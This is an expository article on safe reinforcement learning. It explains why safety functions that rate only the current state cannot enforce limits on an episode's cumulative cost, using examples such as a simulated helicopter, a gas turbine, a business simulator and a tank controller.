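# Per-state safety constraints in reinforcement learning when only the episode's return matters

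## What is at risk when only an episode's total counts?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to do well on average in problems where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints during learning, afterwards, or both.

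One common safeguard is the per-state safety function, which rates an action using only the agent's current state so that a controller can block the action if the rating is bad. This suits dangers that a single action can cause, but other harms build up over time. A trading firm can go bankrupt without making any single ruinous trade, and a bearing wears out over thousands of hours of ordinary use. Whether a function that ignores the past can guard against such harm has a fairly precise answer, but stating it requires some definitions.

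### The terms

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) write as $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. For example, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) trained an agent to hover a simulated helicopter near a target point. $S$ is the set of states, and each state here is twelve numbers that give the helicopter's position, speed, rotation and orientation. $A$ is the set of actions, each of them four control values. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, since wind makes the outcome uncertain. The reward $r(s, a)$ is higher the closer the helicopter stays to its target. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards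 count.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The designer must therefore include in the state any part of the past that affects those probabilities. A state can meet this requirement without recording how much harm has been done so far.

An episode is one run of the task, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$, from a starting state to an end. For the helicopter that is 6,000 steps, or fewer if it crashes. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

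$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. This notation assumes that the agent looks only at the present state. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) distinguishes memoryless policies, which use only the current state, from finite-memory policies, which use a bounded part of the past, and infinite-memory policies, which may use the whole history. The field mostly works with memoryless policies because, in the standard setting (finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, no fixed end), some memoryless policy achieves as high an average return as any policy with memory. That result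 does not automatically carry over once someone adds a limit on harm.

The return is random, because the wind is random and the policy may be too. Its average over episodes is the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G],$$

and the ordinary goal is to find the policy that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible. An average can hide a lot. García and Fernández reprint in their survey a small example by Heger with two policies, one worth $311 + 2\gamma$ on average and the other $310 + 2\gamma$. The ordinary goal picks the first. But the first policy's worst episode brings only $44 + 2\gamma$, while the other never falls below $310 + 2\gamma$. For one point on average, the agent accepts a possible shortfall of 266.

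To measure harm separately from reward, researchers add a cost $c(s, a) \ge 0$ for the harm done in one step. The total cost of an episode is $C = \sum_t c(s_t, a_t)$, with or without discounting, and the budget $d$ is the largest total allowed. A Markov decision process with costs and limits on them is called a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

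"Stay within the budget" can still mean different things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven versions, of which these bear most directly on the difference between a step and a total:

- The average total stays within the budget: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$.
- The total stays within the budget in every episode, with probability 1: $\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le d) = 1$.
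- No single step costs more than a threshold $\xi$, again with probability 1: $\mathbb{P}_\pi(c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$.

The limits on an episode's total cost $C$ are cumulative constraints, and the limit on each step is a state-wise constraint. A cumulative constraint can limit either the average of $C$ across episodes or $C$ in every episode, and the two are very different. If a policy incurs a total cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 6 in the other half, its average is 3, so it meets an average budget of 3 but exceeds that budget in half of its episodes. Many well-known algorithms limit the average, partly because the average cost has the same mathematical form as the expected return, so the same tools work on both. Anyone worried about bankruptcy will probably want the stricter limit on every episode.

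### Two kinds of danger

The helicopter crashes as soon as its speed along any axis exceeds 5 metres per second, it strays more than 20 metres from its target, it spins too fast, or it tilts more than 30 degrees from the orientation it should hold. García and Fernández use the term error state for a state that is itself damaging and ends the episode. Single-step dangers are common in engineering. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors have a maximum torque, where exceeding it even once can irreversibly damage the hardware. Similarly, a car must never get closer than a minimum distance to the one in front.

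In a danger of this kind the damage has an address. There is a step at which it happened, and had the agent been stopped there, the episode would have ended well. (There may have been no way to stop by then, if the helicopter was already falling. So the useful moment to intervene can lie earlier than the crash.)

Danger can also build up over an episode. One of García and Fernández's test problems is a business simulator in which the agent runs a company against five competitors. It sets ten quantities at each of 52 steps, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. The company goes bankrupt if its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. If losses accumulate over the episode, 52 losses of 0.2% each add up to 10.4% and bankrupt the company. The paper classifies bankruptcy as an error state, like the helicopter crash. This fits the last step, where the episode ends, but the last loss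 was no bigger than the others, and avoiding any three of the 52 would have saved the company.

Drug treatment can carry both risks, since a single dose can be too large and so can the total. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a ceiling on each dose, $\text{dose}_t \le d_{\max}$, as a typical state-wise constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is 50 mg and a patient receives ten doses of 40 mg. If the patient's heart tolerates only 300 mg over the whole course, the 400 mg total is harmful even though every dose is within the ceiling. Similarly, a motor can run below its torque limit all year and still fail from accumulated wear.

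Avoiding a danger usually lowers the total reward. The survey by García and Fernández gives the example of a profit-maximising firm that may prefer cautious decisions to avoid bankruptcy, even though caution probably lowers its expected profit. So a limit that is too tight does a different kind of harm, and forbidding everything that carries any danger is not a solution.

### Danger while learning, and danger afterwards

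The agent does not know at the start what its actions do, so it has to explore, trying actions to find out. A standard method is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$ the agent takes the action it currently rates best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random, so each action on a finite list $A$ has at least probability $\varepsilon / |A|$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a helicopter episode of 6,000 steps would contain about 600 random control inputs. In their survey, García and Fernández warn that this sort of exploration may crash the helicopter constantly, and they describe most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions.

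An agent that learns only from its own experience must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. One of the methods that García and Fernández ran for comparison estimates, for each state, the probability of ending in an error state. On the helicopter, it needed around 3,000 episodes before the estimate was good enough to reduce crashes. In the business simulator, there were too few bankruptcies for it to reach that point. The business simulator runs covered only 100 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the helicopter, so these results do not show that bankruptcy is harder to learn than crashing.

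When the danger lies in the episode's total, the agent may not know how much loss an action will cause, and it also does not know how much the rest of the episode will add. A small loss in the first week is harmless if it stays the only one, but it is part of a disastrous total if fifty more follow. The agent cannot distinguish these cases from the first loss alone.

We therefore need to ask when the agent has to be safe, because safety during learning and safety of the finished policy do not guarantee each other. Suppose the agent learns over $K$ episodes, with total costs $C_1, \dots, C_K$, and ends with a policy $\pi_K$. Safety during learning means that $C_k \le d$ for every $k$ from 1 to $K$. Safety of the finished policy means that later episodes run with $\pi_K$ stay within the budget.

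A car-parking task in the same paper shows that the highest reward can come with many collisions. The agent began from a baseline policy that already parked the car without hitting anything, and explored by adding random noise to its actions. With no noise it had no collisions and did not improve. With a little noise it still had no collisions and improved slightly. The noise level that gave the highest reward also led to an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts, and adding still more noise increased collisions and lowered the reward. An engineer who looks only at the best resulting policy would not see the collisions that happened during learning.

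Crashes in a simulator do no physical damage, so one may reasonably care only about the final policy. On real equipment, a robot that learns by crashing repeatedly is unacceptable, as Bista (2026) argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Wachi and colleagues cite planetary exploration and medical treatment as fields where researchers demand safety during learning. Earlier researchers often demanded less. According to the survey by García and Fernández, most methods that build risk into the agent's objective aim for a safe final policy and do not try to make exploration safe.

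Some newer work proves guarantees for the agent both during and after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) places a safety filter between the agent and the world, which replaces any action that would lead out of a set of safe states. If every episode starts inside that set and the filter is perfect, the agent never leaves the set during training, whatever policies it tries. After training, the learned policy is safe and as close to the best safe policy as desired, but this guarantee holds only if the same filter stays on. A perfect filter is a strong assumption, because it must stop every dangerous action and interfere no more than necessary.

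### Ten steps and one state

A very small example is enough to bring out the difficulty with totals. An episode has ten steps, and there is only one state, $s$. At each step the agent can probe or hold. Probing costs 1 and teaches the agent something. Holding costs 0 and teaches it nothing. Damage follows if the total cost of the episode exceeds 3. In symbols,

$$c(s, \text{probe}) = 1, \qquad c(s, \text{hold}) = 0, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{10} c(s, a_t), \qquad \text{damage if } C > 3.$$

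One can picture a machine part on a test bench. Each probe puts a light load on the part and shows a little of how it behaves. The part survives three loads and cracks under a fourth, whenever the fourth comes. There is no discounting, since a load at step ten wears the part as much as a load at step one. At the end of the episode a mechanic fits a new part and the total goes back to zero. (For a real machine the designer would have to choose the length of an episode with some care, because wear does not reset itself.)

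Every episode must stay within the budget of 3; an average of 3 across episodes is not enough. The process is a Markov decision process because the next state is always $s$, whatever the agent does, so the current state contains everything that bears on the next one. But the state doesn't record how many probes the agent has made. During learning, the agent has a strong reason to probe, because probing is the only way it can find anything out.

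A per-state safety function receives the same input at step one, when the part is new, and at step nine, when it may already have taken three loads. No single rating of "probe" in state $s$ can therefore allow the harmless episodes and stop the harmful ones.

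## What do per-state safety functions measure?

In the test-bench example, only a safety function's input mattered, which was the current state and an action. Depending on the design, the function's output can be the worst reward still to come, the probability of a crash, the distance from familiar situations, or the worst future violation of a limit. Most of these quantities cover far more than the next step, so a per-state safety function can still account for long-term consequences.

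### The worst reward still to come

Random exploration could damage an industrial plant. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) proposed a safety function based directly on the reward to let an agent explore one safely. A transition is a single step in which action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$ and brings reward $r$. It is fatal if $r < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer sets. An action is fatal in a given state if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.

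Refusing fatal actions is not enough, because an agent can reach a point from which every course of action may end in a fatal transition sooner or later. The paper therefore sorts states into three classes:

- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical, but at least one action there is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
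- A state is safe if it is neither.

If a car is heading for a cliff, going over the edge is the fatal transition. Once the car is too fast and too close to the edge to stop, it is in a supercritical state, even though nothing bad has happened yet. The state is critical slightly earlier, when the car can still stop if the driver brakes at once but not if the driver accelerates. Further back, the driver can do anything for one more step and still have time to brake.

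These definitions put an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal transition in the same class as an action that is certain to cause one. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, every state might be supercritical. Hans and colleagues therefore require that safe policies exist and that exploration starts in a safe state.

A designer can rarely specify in advance which states are supercritical, so the agent has to estimate which ones are. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates $R^{\pi}_{\min}(s, a)$, the lowest reward that would occur if it took that action and then handed control to a backup policy $\pi$. The agent collects examples of these minimum rewards while it explores and extrapolates from them to actions it has not tried. If the estimate for an action is below $\tau$, the agent should not take that action.

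Many plants already have a basic controller that can serve as the backup policy. Where none exists, the agent must learn one, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the wrong tool, because the policy with the highest average return may pass through a fatal transition on the way. The ordinary method solves the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[ R^a_{s,s'} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right],$$

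where $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward of the transition and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return of taking $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The altered version is

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[ R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a') \right].$$

The altered Bellman equation takes the minimum of the current reward and the value of what follows, instead of adding them. It also uses the worst possible next state instead of averaging over next states. As a result, $Q^*_{\min}(s,a)$ is the lowest single reward the agent would receive, in the worst case, if it took $a$ in state $s$ and then acted to keep that lowest reward as high as possible.

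Suppose one route brings rewards of 5, −2 and 5, and another brings 0, 0 and 0. Without discounting, the ordinary equation gives 8 and 0 and prefers the first route. The altered equation gives −2 and 0 and prefers the second. (The altered equation also has useless solutions. If $Q^*_{\min}$ is the same number everywhere and lower than any reward, both sides are equal. The paper accordingly asks for a non-trivial solution.)

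### A turbine that hums

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a small simulation that they based on a real problem with gas turbines. Operators want maximum power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$, which is never negative. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05. The new humming and the reward are

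$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

The humming grows at every step when the fuel is above 0.5, because the factor $2f$ is greater than 1, and it dies down when the fuel is below 0.5. The threshold is $\tau = -1$.

Suppose the turbine has just reached a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 3. The agent then does the most cautious thing it can and lowers the fuel at every step:

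| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

The third step is fatal, and any other choice of actions makes the humming grow faster. The state at step 0 was therefore supercritical, although its reward was more than twice the best possible policy's average of 1.166. A check on the next reward alone would not detect the problem until step 3, when it is too late. If the backup policy keeps lowering the fuel after step 3, the reward falls to its minimum, about −33, at step 8, when the fuel is at 0.50. The minimum-reward function already gives that −33 at step 0. According to the paper, the particular difficulty of BurnSim is that many supercritical states look fine by their current reward.

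In the first of the paper's two experiments, the backup policy was a fixed rule that raised the fuel when it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. In the second, the agent learned the backup policy with the altered Bellman equation from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. In both, the agent explored outwards from the starting state, trying all the actions that seemed safe at one level before moving to the next. Exploration was safe in both experiments and covered large parts of the state space.

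The researchers then computed policies from the collected data. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which trains a neural network on stored experience, reached the optimal average reward of 1.166 in both experiments. Dynamic programming, which computes values state by state, reached 1.164 with data from the first experiment and 1.132 with data from the second. In this simulation, safe exploration barely reduced final performance.

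The agent explored a smaller area in the second experiment because the teacher's run was short. The learned backup policy was therefore less safe than it could have been, and the safety function rejected some actions earlier than necessary. By definition, $R^{\pi}_{\min}$ measures how bad things would get under one particular backup policy, so a better backup policy would make more actions acceptable.

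BurnSim has only two state variables and no randomness. The paper lists the size of the safety function's own errors as an open question.

### The probability of a crash

A minimum reward does not show how likely the bad outcome is. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) defined risk as a probability in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it is inappropriate to measure the harm of an explosion on the same scale when lives are at stake. Even with a large penalty for explosions, the operator would not know how probable an explosion still is.

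Let $\Phi$ be the set of error states. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability that the episode ends in one of them:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid s_0 = s\right).$$

They then turn this probability into a sum, so that an agent can learn it with standard methods. They add one extra state after the end of the episode, and a cost $\bar c$ that is 1 when the process moves from an error state to this extra state and 0 at every other step. An episode can incur this cost at most once. Its total is therefore 1 if the episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, and the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

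$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bar c_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

This is an ordinary value function, except that it adds up costs and has a discount factor of 1. You can compute it backwards, one step at a time. If an action leads to a state with risk 0.5 in 10% of cases and to a state with risk 0.01 in the other 90%, the action's risk is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$.

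Because this function has no discount, it too measures risk over the whole rest of the episode. A certain crash counts as a risk of 1 however far away it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain crash fifty steps away would count as a risk of about 0.005.

The agent must maximise the ordinary expected return while keeping the risk at or below a limit $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two in a weighted score, $\xi V^{\pi}(s) - \rho^{\pi}(s)$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return from $s$. The weight $\xi$ starts at 0, so the agent first learns to minimise the risk. The weight then rises step by step until the risk in some relevant state exceeds $\omega$. They call the method heuristic, and learning may oscillate when rewards are discounted but the risk is not. One remedy is to learn with a discounted risk and check the limit with the undiscounted one.

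Estimating a probability takes data, including data on failures. García and Fernández ran this method for comparison on the helicopter task. When they used it to balance a pole on a moving cart, the agent did not learn the risk function until around episode 6,000.

### Risk depends on what the state contains

In a Markov decision process, given the current state, the risk depends on future actions but not past ones. Geibel and Wysotzki show what happens when the state contains too little information for this to hold, using a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. At each of 16 steps, the agent chooses how much liquid to let out, while the inflow varies at random. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Each step changes the level by 0.1 times the inflow minus the outflow.

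Suppose the agent's state is only the current step number, and the inflow happens to stay at 0.8. If the agent always lets out 0.55, the smallest amount possible, the level rises by 0.025 per step and passes its limit of 0.75 at the fifteenth. If it always lets out 0.8, the level stays at 0.4. After fourteen steps, the first tank is at its limit and the second is at its starting level, but the state is 14 in both cases, so a risk function of this state has to give both tanks the same number.

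An agent that also stores its past actions can tell the difference, since a long run of low outflows makes an overflow more likely. The paper therefore proposes a state made up of the step number and all past actions, which restores the Markov property. Alternatively, the state can include the measured level of the tank, which is much shorter than the list of past actions and works because the level is a running total of everything that has flowed in and out.

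In the tank example, danger builds up over many harmless steps, and a per-state function can judge it correctly once the state includes the tank's level. The designer of a tank controller would think to measure the level, but it is less obvious that a designer would think to track accumulated money or wear.

### Distance from familiar states

Both functions so far need some experience or knowledge of damage. García and Fernández wanted an agent that never has to visit a crash to learn that crashes are bad. In their 2012 paper they define risk without any reference to harm. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), keeps a memory of cases. Each case consists of a state $s_i$, the action taken there, and an estimate of the return that follows. The risk of a state is

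$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s, s_i) < \theta, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A state close to one in memory is known and has risk 0. All other states are unknown and have risk 1. The threshold $\theta$ is the average distance between one state and the next during a run of the baseline policy.

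In the first of its two phases, PI-SRL copies the baseline policy. Whenever the agent is in an unknown state, the baseline policy chooses the action and the algorithm stores the new case. In known states, the agent repeats the action of the nearest stored case. On the simulated helicopter, storing every case from 100 episodes, some 600,000 in total, produced a copy that crashed continuously. The selective method kept at most 49,735 cases, and that copy did not crash. Its average total reward per episode was about −85,130, slightly worse than the baseline policy's −78,036.

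In the second phase of PI-SRL, the agent tries to improve by adding random noise to its actions in known states. The amount of noise, $\sigma$, sets how much risk it takes. When the agent reaches an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over until the agent is back in a known one. Afterwards, the algorithm learns only from episodes whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. PI-SRL therefore uses an episode's total reward only after the episode is over, to choose what to learn from.

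With small or medium noise, the helicopter never crashed. With more noise it sometimes crashed, but the total reward over 5,000 episodes improved from about −180 million to −76 million. That was close to the −71 million of the evolutionary method that won the helicopter contest at a 2009 competition, which crashed significantly more often.

The rating measures how unfamiliar a state is, not what will happen after it, so a state rated unfamiliar may be harmless and one rated familiar may be right next to an error state. Any foresight comes from the baseline policy, which must be good enough to get the agent out of trouble.

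One of the car-parking experiments shows the problem with familiar states. García and Fernández took a policy that had parked without a collision and raised the standard deviation of the random steering disturbance from 0.1 to 0.3. The car then hit the wall repeatedly, even though they had switched off the agent's exploration. The memory of cases and the distance rule were unchanged, but they had been safe only for the amount of disturbance under which the agent collected the cases.

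On pole balancing, by contrast, the method became safer with time. In the high-noise runs, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000. As the agent improved, its known states moved closer to the upright position and further from the angles at which the pole falls.

### Does the company's state contain its losses?

The same paper applies PI-SRL to SIMBA, the business simulator in which a company goes bankrupt when its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. The baseline policy earned an average of 5.24 million euros per episode, and the copy from the first phase earned 4.02 million. The researchers then ran the second phase ten times at each of five noise levels, with 100 episodes per run.

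The agent never went bankrupt at noise levels of 0, 0.9 and 9. At 90 it earned the highest total reward and went bankrupt a few times. At 900 it went bankrupt more often and earned less. Here a per-state risk function appears to have prevented a harm that builds up over a whole episode.

Whether it really judged the losses depends on what the agent's state contained. The 2012 paper mentions twelve variables but names only three: material costs, financial expenses and economic productivity. *Learning Virtual Agents for Decision-Making in Business Simulators*, an earlier paper by García, Fernández and Borrajo on the same simulator, lists twelve: account value, human resources, material cost, operating margin, financial expenses, pre-tax income, tax, training expenses, bank overdraft, economic productivity, an advertising forecast and sales network effort. The number matches and the list includes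 all three named variables, so PI-SRL very probably used the same twelve.

Net assets and accumulated losses are missing from the list. The simulator produces 174 state variables, from which García and colleagues automatically selected those most useful for predicting the reward, which is the current period's profit. A variable that barely helps predict that profit can still be essential for judging how close the company is to bankruptcy.

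Account value and bank overdraft partly reflect past losses, but they are unreliable measures because the agent can also borrow. Two of its ten decisions at each step concern loans. A company that has lost a million euros and borrowed a million can have the same account value as one that has done neither. Interest on the loan would raise the first company's financial expenses, so the two states would not be identical, but they might still be close enough to count as the same known state.

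The twelve variables may not include everything that affects the next period. Borrajo, Bueno and colleagues (2009) explain in *SIMBA* that demand for a company's product depends on its changes in price, advertising, sales force and training over up to three earlier periods. The list omits most of that history.

What kept the company solvent was probably that the agent stayed close to a profitable baseline policy. This is real protection. A company deep in the red would have figures unlike most of those in memory, and the baseline policy would take over. Still, the risk function does not measure how much of the 10% the company has already lost. (If SIMBA counts only the losses of a single period, the gap matters less. The paper's wording of the rule leaves this open.)

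### The worst future violation

Recent work has returned to the idea behind the minimum-reward function, usually under the name of feasibility or reachability. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, describe the limit on each state with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the state violates the limit. For a speed limit, $h$ could be the current speed minus the highest speed allowed. The safety value of a state under a policy is the worst violation in the whole future, and the best safety value is the lowest that any policy can achieve:

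$$V_h^{\pi}(s_0) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h^*(s_0) = \min_{\pi} V_h^{\pi}(s_0).$$

A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, meaning that some policy can keep the limit from there on forever. For individual actions, the function satisfies

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \max\left\{ h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h^*(s',a') \right\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If one sets $h = \tau - r$, this is the altered Bellman equation of Hans and colleagues with the signs reversed, for a system without randomness. An infeasible state is then the same thing as a supercritical one.

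In practice, a neural network learns $Q_h$ from experience using the equation, discounted slightly so that learning converges. In states that the network classifies as feasible, the agent seeks reward using only actions with $Q_h \le 0$. In other states, it ignores reward and tries to minimize the worst violation.

Li and colleagues pair this function with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in a few steps. A diffusion policy can represent two good ways around an obstacle. A simpler policy that picks actions from a single bell curve has trouble with this, since the middle of the curve may point straight at the obstacle.

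They compared their method with four others on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a "half-cheetah", that must move forwards without exceeding a speed limit. The cost of an episode is the number of steps above the limit, and the budget was 25 such steps.

| Method | What it limits | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | average total cost | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
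| ALGD | average total cost | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RESPO | state-wise violation | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | state-wise violation | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Safe Score Matching | state-wise violation | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

All figures are averages over five training runs, and RESPO trained for ten times as many steps as the others. Safe Score Matching almost never broke the speed limit, and on the half-cheetah it also had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the budget. Part of the gap in violations arises because CAL and ALGD are designed to keep the average at or below 25, so their training doesn't push violations close to zero.

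RAC also uses a state-wise safety value, but it broke the limit at almost every step in two of its five half-cheetah runs. The right definition of safety is of little use if the network learns it badly. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$, accepting only values of $-\varepsilon$ or lower never lets through an unsafe state or action. They also say it is hard to know when such a bound holds, and their experiments used a threshold of 0. Their analysis assumes a system without randomness.

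### From a rating to an action

A rating affects the agent's behaviour only if some mechanism uses it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes three such mechanisms for methods that guarantee safety both during and after learning. All three start from a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ that is 1 if a calculation has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It takes one state and one action as input, but the verification may cover many future steps. One common way to do this is to check that every state the action can lead to lies in a set where some controller can keep the agent indefinitely.

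In action replacement, the agent proposes an action, and if $\varphi$ is 0, a safe action replaces it. The replacement can be a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking removes the unsafe actions beforehand, so the agent can choose only safe ones.

Suppose an agent steers with a number between −1 and 1, and only values from −0.4 to 0.4 are currently safe. If it proposes 0.9, projection changes this to 0.4, while replacement may produce any value in the safe range. The form of masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions shrinks the whole range to fit, so 0.9 becomes 0.36, and 0.2, which was already safe, becomes 0.08. Masking is simpler when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. If it would choose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and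 the first is unsafe, masking removes the first and raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

The choice also affects what the agent learns. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than the middle. Replacement by random sampling spreads them evenly. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three mechanisms kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty to the reward whenever the safety function intervened improved the results further.

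These mechanisms enforce whatever $\varphi$ measures on the state it receives, and none of them adds information about the past. Krasowski and colleagues mention in a footnote that designers often add other safety-relevant quantities to the state. A running total could be added in the same way.

### Ten rewards of −0.9

Suppose an undiscounted episode has ten steps, each with a reward of −0.9, and the threshold is BurnSim's $\tau = -1$. No transition is fatal, because −0.9 is above −1. If the agent can never receive a reward below −0.9, no state is critical or supercritical either. The minimum-reward function is −0.9 at every step, so every step passes, although the return is −9.

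An episode with nine rewards of 0 and one reward of −1.1 contains a fatal transition, although its return is −1.1. The safety function correctly classifies this episode as unsafe if a reward below −1 means a broken turbine. Hans and colleagues designed the function for that kind of damage and do not claim that it limits the sum of rewards. If the total loss is what matters, the function rejects this episode and accepts one with about eight times the loss.

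The altered Bellman equation can even lead the agent to choose the larger total loss. Suppose a backup policy has to choose between ten rewards of −0.9 and one reward of −0.95 followed by nine of 0. The policy picks the first route because its lowest reward is −0.9, compared with −0.95 on the second. This gives a return of −9 instead of −0.95.

The other designs do no better here. With $h = \tau - r$, the worst future violation is −0.1 at every step, which counts as feasible with some margin. The probability of ending in an error state is 0, because the episode has no error state. A designer could treat any total below −5 as an error, but this defines a set of states only if the state records the total. The distance-based function gives 0 wherever the baseline policy has already visited. Since every action passes, masking, replacement and projection never intervene.

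Raising the threshold to −0.8 would make each of the ten transitions fatal and rule out the episode. It would also rule out an episode with one reward of −0.9 and nine of 0, which is harmless if damage begins at a total of −5. Under that limit, five rewards of −0.9 add up to −4.5 and do no damage, but a sixth brings the total to −5.4. No threshold on single rewards can accept the fifth and reject the sixth, because the two rewards are equal. A general proof shows that no function of the current state can do so either, as long as the state leaves out the total so far.

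## Can a check on the current state alone tell safe episodes from harmful ones?

A per-state check turns the rating of a per-state safety function into a yes or no. If harm depends on a total that the state doesn't include, every such check either stops some safe episodes or lets some harmful ones through. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the total is not in the input.

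### Two pasts and one state

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a check on the current state alone cannot always tell safe episodes from harmful ones. Their example is an episode of two steps with a cost budget of 1. The agent first chooses between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1, and both lead to the same state $x$. In $x$ there is a risky action with cost 1. If the first action had cost 0, the risky action brings the total to 1, which is within the budget. If the first action had cost 1, the total becomes 2, which exceeds it. The check receives the same input in both cases, so it either allows the risky action in both and lets a harmful episode through, or blocks it in both and stops a safe one.

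The general argument has the same form. Let $C(h)$ be the cost that a history $h$ has already run up. Suppose two histories $h$ and $h'$ end in the same state, and some continuation of cost $c$ is possible from there such that

$$C(h) + c \le d < C(h') + c.$$

When a safe episode and a harmful one share a continuation, the check receives the same states and actions from that point on, so it passes both or stops both and is wrong about one of them.

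The argument also requires $h'$ to be the start of some safe episode. Otherwise the check could stop $h'$ early without ruling out any safe episode. In the two-step problem, a check that forbids the costly first action avoids the dilemma in $x$, but it also forbids the harmless episode in which the agent incurs a cost of 1 at the start and then doesn't take the risky action.

Different totals in the same state don't always require different answers. At the last step of the test-bench episode, the answer is the same for a part that has taken no loads and one that has taken two, because either can survive one more probe. Only a part that has taken three needs a different answer.

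Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about policies in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, using an example where the agent can go left, which brings a reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the budget is $\Delta$ units, the best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A memoryless policy goes left with the same probability every time, so if that probability is above zero, some episodes will exceed the budget. The only memoryless policy that always stays within the budget goes right immediately, and it earns the least.

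The earlier costs that determine which action is safe need not result from the agent's own choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which the agent reaches a state with two actions. The first has no cost and leads to a reward of 0.5, and the second has a cost of 0.5 and leads to a reward of 1. The budget is 0.5. The agent should take the second action if it arrives with its budget intact, and must take the first if it has already used some. A policy that always takes the same action there either sometimes exceeds the budget or needlessly gives up half the reward when the budget is intact.

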